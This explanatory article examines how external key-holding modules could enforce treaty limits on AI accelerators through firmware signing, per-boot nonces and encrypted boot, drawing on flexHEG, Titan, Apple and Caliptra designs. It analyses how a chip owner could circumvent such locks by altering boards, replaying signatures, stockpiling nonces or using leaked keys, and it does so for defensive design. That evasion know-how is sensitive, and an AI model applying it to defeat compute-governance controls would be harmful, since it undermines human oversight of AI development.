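# Controlling accelerator firmware and secure boot through keys held by an external module

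## What would it mean for an external module to control an accelerator's firmware?

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, such as an NVIDIA data-center GPU or a Google TPU. It depends on firmware, which the US standards institute NIST defines as software that provides low-level control of the hardware and stays in the device's memory when the power goes off. Some researchers who study how to police AI development want to add a separate device, the external module, that would sit beside the accelerator and hold a cryptographic key. The accelerator would start only with firmware that the module had approved.

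A firmware lock would work because an accelerator does nothing useful without firmware. On NVIDIA's Ampere generation of GPUs, small processors inside the chip run start-up code that sets memory timings, turns on the power supplies in the right order, configures the clocks and manages heat. Most of the GPU is considered unusable until this code finishes, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Device Initialization (devinit)* page, and the code has to run again whenever the chip wakes from suspension. Other firmware then manages the chip while it works. Accelerator designs are mostly trade secrets, so an owner who wanted to write substitute firmware would first have to work out what the original does. But firmware is also just a file, so people can withhold, encrypt or replace it long after the chip has left the factory.

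### From boot ROM to working firmware

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the file's hash. Changing one bit of the file gives a quite different hash, and for a good hash function nobody knows how to construct a second file with the same hash. A chip can therefore check a file of many megabytes by computing its hash and comparing it with a stored hash of 48 bytes.

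To sign a file, the signer computes a digital signature from the file's hash with a secret private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can produce it, as NIST explains in its signature standard. A chip therefore needs no secret of its own to check a signature. Symmetric encryption, by contrast, uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt a file, so whatever decrypts the firmware must have access to that key.

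A signature proves who approved a firmware file but leaves it readable, while encryption hides the file but proves little about where it came from. The Open Compute Project's *Hardware Secure Boot*, a specification from an industry group that shares data-center hardware designs, therefore allows encrypted firmware but still requires a signature on it.

Secure boot applies these tools to start-up by requiring each piece of code to pass a check before it runs. The sequence has to begin with code that nobody can alter, so the manufacturer fixes the first code the chip runs, the boot ROM, in the silicon. The chip also has fuses, which are bits of memory that can be written once and never reset. All the later checks depend on the correctness of one component, called the root of trust. It is internal if it sits on the accelerator's own die and external if it sits on another chip.

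Take a simplified accelerator that starts in three stages, from boot ROM to a small bootloader to the main firmware. At the factory, the maker burns the hash of its public key into fuses. (Storing the hash takes less space than storing the key, as Arm's *Platform Security Boot Guide* (2020) points out.) The bootloader, its signature and the full public key sit in flash memory on the board, where anyone with the right tools can overwrite them. At power-on:

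1. The boot ROM copies the key, the bootloader and the signature into memory inside the chip, so that nobody can swap the code between the check and its use.
2. It hashes the public key and compares the result with the fuses. A match means that the key is the maker's.
3. It uses that key to check the signature on the bootloader, and runs the bootloader if the signature is good.
4. The bootloader checks the main firmware in the same way and starts it.

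The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* page describes much the same pattern in NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell accelerators, with a dedicated security processor at the start of the chain. Whoever holds the private key that matches the fuses decides what such a chip will run. Normally the accelerator's maker holds this key, which is called the vendor signing key. The whole chain also depends on its first check, because if an attacker can get the boot ROM to accept a false bootloader, that bootloader can accept anything.

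### Giving a second party a veto

An accelerator with secure boot already runs only firmware that its vendor has approved. The proposal adds a second approval that depends on a key held by the external module, not the vendor.

In one version, the module holds a private signing key, and the chip accepts only firmware signed by both the vendor and the module. The Open Compute Project specification already provides for devices that check both a manufacturer's and a customer's signature, and it requires that neither signature override the other. In the second version, the firmware arrives encrypted, and the accelerator cannot read it unless the module decrypts it or releases the decryption key.

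In both versions, the accelerator's own boot code must check for the module's approval and halt without it, because the module does not physically stop anything itself. The scheme therefore depends on what the maker has built into the chip.

The idea comes from work on how states that distrust each other could verify a limit on AI computing. Accelerators are a natural focus for verification because training the largest models takes thousands of them and very few companies can make them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would monitor declared computing centers with inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and mechanisms on the chips. Where these could not give enough assurance, the hardware would have to stay switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for such agreements in *How to Catch a GPU*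 (2026). Four include verification mechanisms on the chip, and three include licensing through firmware, under which an accelerator needs a permit to operate. In late November, Shih, Song and colleagues discussed how the US and China might pursue research on verification that both could trust (*US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, 2026).

The main obstacle is trust. A neutral inspector could examine everything and report only whether each side had kept the rules, but Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, doubt that the major powers would accept anyone in that role. Relying on the chips' existing security would instead require trusting the chips' maker. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that commercial designers plan for weaker attackers and face tight release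 dates, and that buyers are poorly placed to judge the result. A state might also fear a deliberate weakness. Aarne and Petrie cite speculation that the US National Security Agency planted flaws in two American encryption standards.

Their answer is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which they and their colleagues describe in three reports for the British research agency ARIA, building on a concept of David Dalrymple's. A flexHEG has two parts. The guarantee processor is an auxiliary chip that monitors the accelerator, signs claims about what it does and, if so configured, enforces rules. The secure enclosure is a casing that protects both chips against tampering. Anyone from the accelerator's owner to a quorum of states could be given the power to set the rules. Petrie and colleagues suggest, for instance, that the owner could be required to update the guarantee processor's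 own firmware, perhaps every three months, and that the processor could block the accelerator if the latest update had not been installed.

In its full form, the guarantee processor sits between the accelerator and the outside world and has access to all the data that passes between them. A module that holds only a boot key does much less. It controls which firmware runs but cannot distinguish permitted computations from forbidden ones, so the firmware has to enforce any further restrictions the parties want. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the simple example of firmware that stops working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews its authorization. Such firmware is of little use if the owner can replace it, and the module is there to prevent that.

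The main reason to put the key in a separate device is that rival states could inspect it. A security processor can be small and simple, it need not be fast, and its designers can publish every detail without revealing how the accelerator works. Inspectors could then pick finished modules at random, scan them and compare them with the published design. If doubts remained, two blocs could each build a processor to the same specification, and the device would lock whenever their outputs differed. Aarne and Petrie think the extra cost might be bearable if it raised the security overhead from, say, 5% to 10%.

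An external module might also be deployed sooner than built-in hardware, but this advantage is weaker for a boot key than for other add-ons, because plugging in a module has no effect on a boot ROM that wasn't designed to use one. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that accelerators with built-in flexHEG hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. Retrofitted parts or firmware changes might be ready in two to four years if integration went smoothly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most needed for treaties were also the least mature, so a faster option would be useful.

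States could examine every gate of the open module and still have to trust the proprietary accelerator that is supposed to obey it, or find some other way to check it. One response is to place the trusted equipment farther from the accelerator. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that records traffic on a data center's connection to the outside world for later verification. This approach requires nothing from the accelerators, but unlike a boot key, it would not prevent an unapproved chip from running.

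### The owner as the adversary

Secure boot usually protects a device's owner from other people. The Open Compute Project specification, for example, requires that control of a device can pass completely to a new owner, whose keys then replace the supplier's or take precedence over them. With a treaty module, secure boot must instead constrain the owner.

Different attacks matter when the adversary is the accelerator's owner. Arm's guide excludes attackers who disturb a chip's power supply or clock to make a check malfunction, or who open the chip and probe it with laboratory equipment. That exclusion is acceptable for many products because a thief or remote hacker rarely has a month alone with the hardware, but an accelerator's owner has years. The adversary to plan for is an owner, possibly a state, that keeps the accelerators in its own buildings, can sacrifice some of them, has specialists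 and good laboratories, and wants to run firmware the module never approved on thousands of chips.

The number of chips matters as much as the attacker's skill. A spy may need to break into only one device to steal an AI model's weights, but an owner who wants to escape a licensing rule might have to modify thousands or millions, as Petrie and Aarne observe. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which used 2,048 accelerators to train its V3 model, and Meta, which used 16,000 for the largest Llama 3. A laboratory that bypasses the lock on a single accelerator after months of work has shown that the lock has a flaw, but has not gained the means to train a frontier model.

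Suppose that discovering a method costs *F*, applying it to one accelerator costs *c*, and a share *p* of attempts succeed. If a failed attempt ruins the chip, freeing *N* accelerators costs about *F* + *cN*/*p*, plus the price of the *N*(1 − *p*)/*p* ruined chips. For example, if a physical attack takes a technician one day and works four times in five, freeing 10,000 accelerators takes 12,500 attempts and ruins 2,500 chips. That is a year's work for 50 technicians who each work 250 days. A state could manage that, though it might struggle to keep it secret. If the owner can instead exploit a flaw by loading a file, *F* may be large, but *c* is close to zero.

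Some attacks are expensive on the first device but cheap on the rest. If every module held the same secret key, an owner who destroyed one module to extract it could then unlock the whole fleet. The cost of breaking one device is therefore a poor guide to the scheme's security unless we also know what the attacker obtains by breaking it. For physical attacks, the crucial figure is the cost per device, *c*, about which little is known. Petrie and Aarne think that nation-states can probably defeat the best enclosures now available, but find *c* hard to estimate.

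How much protection an accelerator needs depends on whether its owner cares about being caught. Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert adversaries, who cheat only if they expect to escape notice, from overt ones, who break the rules openly. Detection can deter covert adversaries, so a tamper-evident casing, which shows inspectors that someone has opened it, may be enough against them. A state can hardly open thousands of casings and count on nobody noticing. Ansari similarly argues that hardware for AI governance should aim for tamper evidence, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards do, rather than for unbreakable hardware.

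This is persuasive for a state that wants to remain in the treaty. It does not help once a state has expelled the inspectors and kept the accelerators, because other governments then already know what a broken seal would show. Koopmanschap and Barten fall back on cutting the power to a whole facility, but that does not help much either unless someone other than the owner can reach the switch. Against an overt adversary, the mechanism has to prevent use. This requires a tamper-responsive enclosure, which erases keys or disables the chip when someone breaks in, or a boot lock that keeps working unattended.

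Prevention can be useful even if it is temporary. Petrie and Aarne's standard is that the burden of circumvention should outweigh the benefit for most actors in most circumstances, and the time it takes is part of that burden. If an owner needed a year to find a method and another year to apply it across the fleet, other governments would have up to two years to respond.

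## How could the chip require the module's signature at every boot?

A boot lock can delay an owner for a year or more only if it keeps working after the owner stops cooperating. To tie the accelerator's start-up to the module, designers could have the module stop the accelerator from starting until the module has checked the firmware, sign each firmware release once, or sign a new message from the accelerator at every boot. Only the last option keeps the accelerator dependent on the module.

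### Holding the accelerator in reset

A chip in reset has power but runs no code. It starts when the voltage on its reset wire changes, then reads its first replaceable code from a flash memory chip on the board. A module connected to both the reset wire and the flash memory can therefore control when the chip starts and what it reads.

Google designed the first version of such a module, called Titan, in 2014. According to Google's *Titan hardware chip* page, Titan can serve a server's main processor, the controller that manages a server board, or a machine-learning accelerator. When the power comes on:

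1. Titan holds the processor in reset while it tests its own memory and checks its own firmware.
2. It reads the processor's firmware from the flash memory and checks the signature. Until the check succeeds, it blocks the processor's access to the flash.
3. It releases the processor from reset, and the processor boots from the firmware that Titan has checked.

NVIDIA's H100 accelerator also relies on a separate chip to check its firmware, according to a product brief that Petrie (2024) quotes in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*.

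This design is attractive because the processor needs no new features. McCune and Altherr (2017) report in *A Vendor-Agnostic Root of Trust for Measurement* that Google tried Titan with server boards, board controllers and network cards, and that it worked alongside Intel's own boot check. A treaty could use the same approach with accelerators whose makers never planned for a module. The board does need some re-engineering. Google had to slow the connection to the flash memory, which lengthened start-up, and plug-in cards only just started in time for the host computer to detect them.

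But the decision is still made outside the accelerator, which receives only a voltage change and a stream of data. Neither proves that the module approved the boot. The design assumes that nobody alters the board, and Google can assume this because it owns both the boards and the modules. McCune and Altherr even had to design boards that could run without Titan in case it proved unreliable, and they came to see this as an advantage because users could then supply their own module.

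An owner subject to a treaty could modify or replace the board and start the accelerator without the module. The vendor's secure boot would still run, so the owner could load only firmware signed by the vendor, but that might include ordinary firmware with no treaty restrictions.

The cost of this attack is the cost of altering each board, for which there seems to be no public estimate. Experience with personal computers suggests it could be low. In *Not Discrete Enough*, Werling, Zahin and Seifert (2025) needed less than ten minutes and at most five dollars' worth of equipment per machine to restart a separate security chip without restarting its host. They recommend building the security chip's functions into the main chip.

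Requiring the module to get permission from someone else does not make the chip require the module's signature. *The PIT-Cerberus Framework* (Podder, Sovereign and colleagues, 2024) describes a module that keeps a computer from booting until the manufacturer's server has confirmed the user's identity. This protects computers from firmware tampering during shipment, but the processor takes no part in the exchange between the module, the user and the server. Podder and colleagues exclude attackers who replace the module from their threat model, and suggest tamper-proof seals on the packaging if that is a concern.

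The fix is to put the check on the die, so that the accelerator itself can verify the module's approval. Google has moved some of its own checks inward, using integrated roots of trust in newer Titan systems to counter devices that an attacker inserts into the wiring. It now also pairs Titan with Caliptra, a root of trust inside the chip package.

### Signing each release once

The simplest check on the die is a dual signature, one from the vendor and one from the module. When the vendor releases version 12 of the firmware, the module signs the firmware's hash and version number with the module key. The owner stores this signature in flash memory beside the vendor's. At each boot, the boot ROM checks both signatures and halts if either is missing or wrong. Altering the board no longer helps, because rewiring it cannot produce a signature.

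The signature requirement lets the module block new firmware releases. If the vendor later wrote firmware without the treaty's restrictions, the accelerator would not run it until the module had signed it. The accelerator does not need to generate random numbers or communicate with the module, and one module could sign for an entire fleet.

However, the module loses control of a release as soon as it signs it. The signature is a file that depends only on the firmware, which stays the same from one boot to the next. Suppose the module signs version 12 in January, and in June the parties to the treaty decide that the accelerators must stop. The module can stop signing new releases, but the January signature is still valid. The owner can unplug the module, copy the signature to every accelerator that recognizes the same module key, and run version 12 for as long as the hardware lasts. This takes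 no special skill, costs almost nothing per chip, and doesn't require finding a flaw, since every accelerator is working as designed.

Apple had this problem with its phones. Its servers signed each installation of the operating system for a particular device, and Apple could stop signing versions with known security holes. But attackers saved the servers' earlier replies and used them to reinstall the old versions, as Gosnell, Hauck and colleagues (2013) describe in an Apple patent, *Ticket-based personalization*.

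An expiry date on the signature would limit the damage, but only if the accelerator had a clock that its owner could not set back. The parties could also retire version 12 by raising the rollback counter on every accelerator to 13. But the owner holds the accelerators and will not raise the counter if they want to keep using version 12. Petrie suggests that owners could use attestation to show that they have raised it, but this helps only while they want to show compliance.

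### Signing every boot

The accelerator has to put a new value, called a nonce, into the message to be signed at each boot so that old signatures won't work. Petrie (2024) proposed that chips without secure memory for recording used licenses send a request containing random data at each boot, which a regulator would sign. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a later design that builds the exchange into small circuits spread across the accelerator. Each circuit generates a nonce and checks the signed reply with a public key fixed in the silicon.

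Both of these proposals authorize the use of a chip, whatever approved firmware it is running. A boot lock can use the same exchange, but it must also tie the approval to particular firmware. Let *h* be the hash of the firmware, *v* its version number, *d* the accelerator's device identity, *n* the nonce and *r* the value of the rollback counter. The accelerator boots only if all three of these conditions hold:

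- Verify(vendor key, *h* and *v*) succeeds, which means that the vendor signed this file under this version number.
- Verify(module key, *h*, *v*, *d* and *n*) succeeds, which means that the module approved this file for this accelerator in answer to this request.
- *v* ≥ *r*.

Besides its key, the module holds a list of the releases it may approve and a list of the accelerators it serves.

For example, take accelerator number 1047. Its rollback counter is at 11, and its flash memory contains version 12 of the firmware, whose hash begins with 9f3c. One boot then goes as follows:

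1. The boot ROM copies the firmware, its version number and the vendor's signature into memory on the die. It computes the hash, 9f3c….
2. It checks the vendor's signature on the hash and the version number, and confirms that 12 is not below 11.
3. It generates a random nonce, say 5b20…, keeps a copy on the die, and sends the module four values: 9f3c…, 12, 1047 and 5b20….
4. The module finds 9f3c… on its list of approved releases, confirms that this is version 12, and finds 1047 on its list of accelerators. It signs the four values together and returns the signature.
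5. The boot ROM checks the signature against the four values in its own memory. The check succeeds, so it erases the nonce and starts the firmware.

If the accelerator restarts the next day, it generates a different nonce, say e871…. The old signature covers 5b20…, so it fails the check. The module must sign the new nonce before the accelerator can start. If the owner has removed the module, no valid reply arrives and the accelerator stays off.

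The owner can read these messages, delay them or carry them by hand without weakening the scheme. Any change to the signed values makes the last check fail, so the wiring between the module and the accelerator does not have to be trustworthy, unlike in a design where the module controls the reset wire. The messages are also short. With a 48-byte hash, a 4-byte version number, a 32-byte identity and a 16-byte nonce, the request takes 100 bytes, and a common type of signature takes 96.

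Signatures that could withstand a quantum computer are longer than conventional ones. The open-source security chip project OpenTitan reserves eight kilobytes for one in its draft protocol for transferring a chip to a new owner. That protocol uses much the same message, with a device identity and a 64-bit nonce in each signed command. The chip replaces the nonce after every command it accepts.

Signing every boot keeps the accelerator dependent on the module, but the treaty's parties also need a way to control the module. If the owner expels the inspectors but keeps the module, the module will go on approving version 12. The parties could design it to stop signing unless they renew its authorization. Petrie argues for this kind of dead man's switch in accelerators, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown, shielded location. The same argument applies to a module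 in the owner's building.

### What each part of the message prevents

Without the nonce, every boot of version 12 on accelerator 1047 would produce the same message. The owner could save one of the module's replies and reuse it indefinitely, just as they could reuse a signature on the release.

A short nonce has nearly the same weakness. The module cannot distinguish the accelerator's requests from those of a computer the owner has connected in its place, so the owner could invent requests and save the replies. If the module signed 100 requests a second, the owner would have about 3.2 billion replies after a year. There are only 4.3 billion possible 32-bit nonces, so the accelerator would then start without the module on roughly three attempts out of four. With a 64-bit nonce, the owner would need nearly six billion restarts on average to hit a saved one, or about 11,000 years at one restart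 a minute. Petrie's 2025 design uses 128 bits, which makes a match practically impossible. The module could also limit how often it signs.

The nonce must be unpredictable as well as new. Because a random number generator is hard to verify, Petrie suggests combining a fixed identity with a counter instead. A counter never repeats a value, and counting one license a day for five years would take only about 2,000 bits of write-once memory. But its values are predictable, so an owner could have the module sign the next thousand in advance. To prevent this, the accelerator would have to sign its requests with its own key so that the module could reject forged ones. In a 2024 paper, Petrie raises a similar worry about owners stockpiling licenses, and suggests that regulators require attestation that the old licenses have been used before issuing more.

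A nonce prevents replay only if the accelerator compares it with the one it sent. Sokolov (2026), in *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, found that open-source software for checking attestation reports omitted this comparison. For one type of security chip, the software verified the signature and the measurements but did not check the nonce inside the signed report. It copied the session's nonce into its own result, which hid the omission. When Sokolov submitted an old report in a new session, the software accepted it. Adding one line of code and a rule comparing the two nonces made it reject the same report. Sokolov found the same omission in the code for a second type of report, but the code for three other types compared the nonces correctly. In the boot protocol, the accelerator avoids this mistake by checking the signature against the nonce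 in its own memory and ignoring any copy in the reply.

The accelerator must also erase old nonces. According to Gosnell and colleagues, attackers who could recover a used nonce and make a device accept it again could defeat the protection. Their design keeps the nonce in storage that the device can erase completely, sends out only its hash, and makes it expire, for example after an hour or at the next restart. An accelerator that makes a new nonce at every boot can keep it in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off.

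The device identity in each request specifies which accelerator the module is approving. A nonce alone ensures that each reply works on only one accelerator, but that could be any accelerator. An owner could then forward the requests of thousands of undeclared chips to a single module and return its replies to them. The module prevents this by refusing to sign requests whose device identity is not on its list. If the owner substitutes the identity of a listed accelerator, the module signs, but the undeclared chip rejects the signature because it checks the signature against its own identity.

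This works only if the owner cannot change the identity stored in the chip. It also doesn't prove that the module is nearby, since the owner could forward a listed accelerator's requests from another building. Makers could instead pair each accelerator with one module, so that the accelerator recognizes only that module's key. The key would then identify the accelerator, but a broken module would leave a working accelerator useless.

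The message has to include the firmware file's hash because a version number may not identify a single file. A vendor can sign several files as version 12, perhaps including one for its own engineers that lacks some restrictions. If the module approved only the version number, the owner could obtain approval for version 12 and load the less restricted file. If the accelerator has several pieces of firmware, the hash has to cover all of them. In *Ticket authorized secure installation and boot*, Apple's Hauck and Brouwer (2013) describe an approval in which one signature covers a list of hashes and version numbers for all the parts. This prevents anyone from combining separately signed parts of different releases.

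The version number adds the least, because the hash already identifies the file. It matters if the module follows a rule such as "version 12 or later" and takes the number from the request. If the signed message left out the version, an owner could submit version 9's hash labeled as version 12 and get a valid signature. The accelerator would then run version 9 if its rollback counter still allowed it. If the module's signature also covers the version, the accelerator compares the 12 in the signed message with the 9 the vendor signed and rejects the mismatch. Leaving the version out of the vendor's signature would be worse, because the owner could relabel any old firmware with a higher number and pass the rollback check.

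### Apple's firmware approvals

Apple already runs a system of this kind. It reports more than 2.35 billion active devices, and every device with an Apple-designed chip must contact the company's servers to update its software. According to Apple's *Secure software updates* page, the device sends the server hashes of the parts it is about to install, a nonce, and the chip's unique identity number, the ECID. If the hashes match versions that Apple currently permits, the server adds the ECID and signs the result. When the device starts, its boot code checks that the signature is Apple's and that it matches both the software and the device's own ECID.

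The ECID prevents people from using one device's approval for old software on another device, and the nonce prevents them from saving the server's reply for later use. Apple has tied these approvals to a nonce since version 5.0 of its iPhone software, according to The iPhone Wiki's *APTicket* page. Apple can block new installations of a flawed version by no longer signing it.

Apple also guards against mistakes by the signer. According to Apple's *LocalPolicy signing-key creation and management* page, the certificate for a signing key can specify what a valid signature must contain. An approval signed with a key for individual devices is valid only if it includes an ECID. The certificate for the module key could similarly require both a device identity and a nonce, so that a faulty module could not issue an approval that worked on every accelerator.

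An iPhone obtains Apple's approval when it installs software, then stores the approval and checks the software against it at later boots. If Apple stops signing a version, phones that already have it continue to start. An accelerator would instead have to obtain new approval from the treaty module at every boot. Needing a working network connection at every start would be a heavy burden for a phone, but an accelerator could get its reply from a module on the same board.

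Apple's Macs come somewhat closer to continuing control. On models with Apple's own processors, the boot code also checks a local security policy against a secret value in protected storage. When the Find My service, which locates and locks lost devices, puts a Mac into an inactive state, the Mac can remove this value, and the installed operating system will no longer start. Apple can therefore disable software it has already approved. But the instruction has to reach the Mac, so a thief who keeps the Mac offline can presumably go on using the software that already runs on it. An accelerator that needs the module's signature at every boot, by contrast, will not start if its owner disconnects it from the module.

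Apple's system shows that secure boot can depend on fresh, device-specific signatures across a huge number of devices. But Apple is both the vendor and the approver, while an accelerator maker would have to build a check that enforces another party's decisions.

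## What changes if the module decrypts the firmware instead?

If encryption replaces the second signature check, the accelerator still needs checks much like those in the signing design. An accelerator separated from its module has nothing to run as long as the firmware is unreadable without a key that only the module has. But an owner who obtains the plain firmware or the key can copy it, and without those checks a single copy might start a whole fleet.

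### Decrypting in the module or on the die

In the simpler form, the module decrypts the firmware and passes the unencrypted code to the accelerator, which needs no decryption hardware and no secret of its own. However, the unencrypted code crosses the board at every boot. An owner who records it once can then supply it to every accelerator, because the accelerators cannot distinguish the copy from code sent by the module. The design therefore works only if the firmware stays secret after it leaves the module.

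In the other design, the module releases a key, typically 32 bytes, and the accelerator decrypts the firmware in on-die memory. The key crosses the board, but the decrypted firmware does not.

Both forms still need the vendor's signature. The build process in Arm's *RSE image encryption*, for example, signs and encrypts every firmware file. It uses the AES cipher in counter mode, which hides a file's contents but does not detect changes to it. Someone who has the plain and encrypted versions of a file can produce a valid encryption of a different file of the same length without knowing the key. The signature check stops the chip from accepting that substitute.

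### Wrapping the firmware key for each chip

It is easier for a vendor to encrypt the firmware once with a firmware key, *K*, and then encrypt, or "wrap", *K* separately for each accelerator than to encrypt the whole firmware separately for each one. An accelerator with its own secret key, *D*, uses *D* to unwrap *K* and then uses *K* to decrypt the firmware. Another accelerator has a different secret key, so it cannot use the same wrapped key. With 10,000 accelerators and a 20-megabyte file, encrypting the firmware separately would take up 200 gigabytes per release. A common method turns a 32-byte key into a 40-byte wrapped key, so 10,000 wrapped keys take up only 400 kilobytes.

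Makers of smaller chips already use layers of keys like this. On boards from the embedded-computer company Digi, one key encrypts the boot files, while the security hardware protects stored data with a random key that it encrypts under another key. Vendors can also change keys between releases. Texas Instruments' *AM261x MCU+ SDK 11.00.00* describes a boot ROM that derives its decryption key from a long-lived secret and a public random value, and advises customers to change that value with each firmware upgrade. MCUboot, an open-source bootloader, requires *encrypted images* to each have their own key record. If the key changes with each release, a leaked key for version 12 can't decrypt version 13, although an owner may choose to keep running version 12.

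Wrapping ties the firmware to particular chips, but if the wrapped key sits in flash memory beside the firmware, the accelerator can start without the module. The module therefore has to keep the wrapped key and supply it at each boot. As with signatures, its reply also has to depend on a new value from the accelerator. Otherwise, the owner could record the 40 bytes once for each accelerator and then discard the module.

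### Deriving the module's key from its enclosure

A physically unclonable function, or PUF, derives a key from tiny hardware differences that nobody can deliberately reproduce. Many PUFs measure the chip itself, for example the pattern of ones and zeros its memory cells settle into at power-on. Microchip's *Encryption, Decryption and Authentication* describes a product that uses a PUF to wrap the customer's boot-decryption keys. This hides the keys from someone who scans the chip's storage, but opening the case does not necessarily destroy them.

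Petrie and Aarne suggest measuring the enclosure instead. Its walls could contain a conductive mesh whose electrical properties vary slightly from one enclosure to the next. When the power comes on, the module would measure the mesh and derive a key from it, which would unlock the module's other secrets. Drilling through the wall would change the mesh and make the key unrecoverable. This needs no battery, because the module does not have to detect the break-in and erase anything.

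The protection is weaker while the module is running. Deriving the key might take seconds, whereas sensors that monitor the enclosure continuously can respond in milliseconds. An attacker might also use fine probes or a laser to read the key from the module's wiring after the module has derived it. The module needs the same key each time to decrypt the same stored secret, so PUFs that can generate many different keys do not solve this problem. Petrie and Aarne propose arranging the wiring so that nobody can reach it without first destroying the mesh. A module could combine this with continuous sensors, but it would then need a battery again.

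### Would one leak unlock every accelerator?

Petrie and Aarne raise a more basic objection to relying on the enclosure's key. If the key decrypts firmware that the accelerator needs, a sophisticated adversary would have to obtain the decrypted firmware only once to unlock all its devices. A single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

A leak of the unencrypted firmware is quite plausible. The manufacturer's engineers need it for development and testing, and no enclosure around a module can protect the copies on their computers. A treaty would probably give more people access, because inspectors would want to read the firmware before trusting the restrictions in it. With the signing design, the manufacturer could publish the firmware without giving anyone the power to approve it.

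An owner who obtains leaked firmware can run it only if the accelerator also runs unencrypted firmware, or if the owner can encrypt the code in a form the accelerator accepts. The boot ROM can rule out the first possibility by refusing all unencrypted firmware.

Whether an owner can run leaked code depends on which keys the accelerator accepts. If it accepts any key, the owner can choose one, encrypt the leaked code with it and supply both. Requiring the key to arrive wrapped under the chip's own secret prevents this. If the key is wrapped with the chip's public key instead, the module must also sign the wrapped key, because anyone can encrypt a message to a public key.

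The vendor can also make leaked code useless by signing the encrypted file instead of the plain one, because neither the plain code nor a new encryption of it would then have a valid signature. A leaked key would be more dangerous, since the owner already has the signed encrypted file and needs only the key to decrypt it. An employee could take the key as well as the code.

Suppose a fleet has 10,000 accelerators, each with its own module. A specialist team needs ten days to attack a module and succeeds half the time, and a failed attempt destroys the module's secrets. If all the modules hold the same key and the accelerators accept it from anyone, the team needs two attempts on average, so the owner can start the whole fleet after about 20 days.

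If each accelerator has a different secret, the owner has to attack every module. That takes 100,000 team-days, or four years for 100 teams that each work 250 days a year. Only about 5,000 accelerators would then start without their modules, and the other 5,000 would be locked. The table shows how many accelerators each kind of leak would free, assuming that a plain copy passes the signature check in the first arrangement and that the vendor signs only the encrypted file in the other two.

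| What the owner obtains | Accelerators also run plain firmware | Encrypted firmware only, one shared key | Encrypted firmware only, a secret for each chip |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The plain firmware | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| The secrets in one module | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| The manufacturer's list of all keys | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

As the last row shows, separate secrets lose most of their value if someone keeps a list of them. The manufacturer could avoid this by having each chip generate its own secret and share it only with its module, but inspectors would have to be confident that the factory kept no copy.

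Petrie and Aarne also mention encrypting an accelerator's tuned coefficients, settings it needs to work properly. If these differed enough between chips, a leaked set would unlock only one accelerator. But an owner who obtained the tuning procedure could produce new settings for the rest.

The objection therefore holds for any scheme that depends on keeping the firmware secret. An accelerator that rejects unencrypted firmware and accepts keys only from its own module avoids the problem, but the manufacturer has to build both rules into the die.

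### Encrypted boot in Caliptra 2.1

Caliptra, the root of trust that Google now pairs with Titan, is an open-source design that manufacturers can build into data-center chips, including accelerators. CHIPS Alliance, an open-source hardware group, publishes it, and version 2.1 added support for encrypted firmware. The design has two small processors. The Caliptra core holds keys and does the cryptography, while a control unit runs the chip maker's own start-up code and manages the rest of the chip. The control unit's main firmware can arrive encrypted. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Runtime Firmware v2.1* and CHIPS Alliance's *Reference ROM Specification* describe the boot as follows:

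1. The control unit's boot ROM requests an encrypted download. The core loads its own firmware and a signed list of approved hashes. It then copies the encrypted file into the control unit's memory and checks it against the list, but does not start it.
2. The control unit imports a 256-bit key into the core or has the core derive one.
3. The core hashes the encrypted file again to confirm that nothing has changed.
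4. The core decrypts the file in place, so the plain code replaces the encrypted code in the same memory. It also checks a 16-byte tag that would reveal a wrong key or an altered file.
5. The control unit asks the core to activate the firmware. The core agrees only if this boot began with a request for an encrypted download and the control unit's firmware is not already active. The control unit then restarts and runs the decrypted code.

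CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Hardware Specification* (2025) also requires that only the core can read or write the memory for this code until the core gives the control unit permission. The decrypted firmware therefore stays on the die.

The key can come from inside or outside the chip. The core can use a secret unique to the device to derive a key that stays the same across restarts. According to CHIPS Alliance's boot ROM specification, *Caliptra*, this secret comes from fuses or a PUF. A derived key protects the firmware from being copied, but gives an external module no role, because the chip already has everything it needs to start.

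An imported key could come from a module, since the specification doesn't say where the control unit should get it and each chip maker adapts the control unit's boot ROM to its own product. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK* describes an optional mode in which a controller elsewhere on the board can send commands to this boot ROM during start-up. This may be a suitable connection for the module. The listed commands test the connection and help to recover ownership records, but none delivers a firmware key. A chip maker could add such a command, but only before manufacture.

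Caliptra also doesn't force a chip to use encryption. The core's boot ROM accepts one command for plain firmware and another for encrypted firmware, and the control unit chooses between them. To make the module necessary, an accelerator maker would have to write a control-unit boot ROM that never requests plain firmware.

Caliptra limits the damage from leaked code. The signed list contains the hash of the encrypted file, and the decrypted file does not match that hash. To run the leaked copy, the owner would need a new list that included its hash, signed by both the chip's vendor and the holder of the owner's signing key.

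### Protecting the key on its way to the chip

Sending a key from the module to the accelerator exposes the key on the board. Disk encryption on personal computers has had the same problem. Programs such as Microsoft's BitLocker can rely on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that releases the disk key if the computer has started normally. In many laptops the TPM is a separate chip, and the key travels to the main processor unencrypted. Researchers have repeatedly recovered disk keys by recording this traffic with inexpensive equipment, without breaking the TPM or the encryption.

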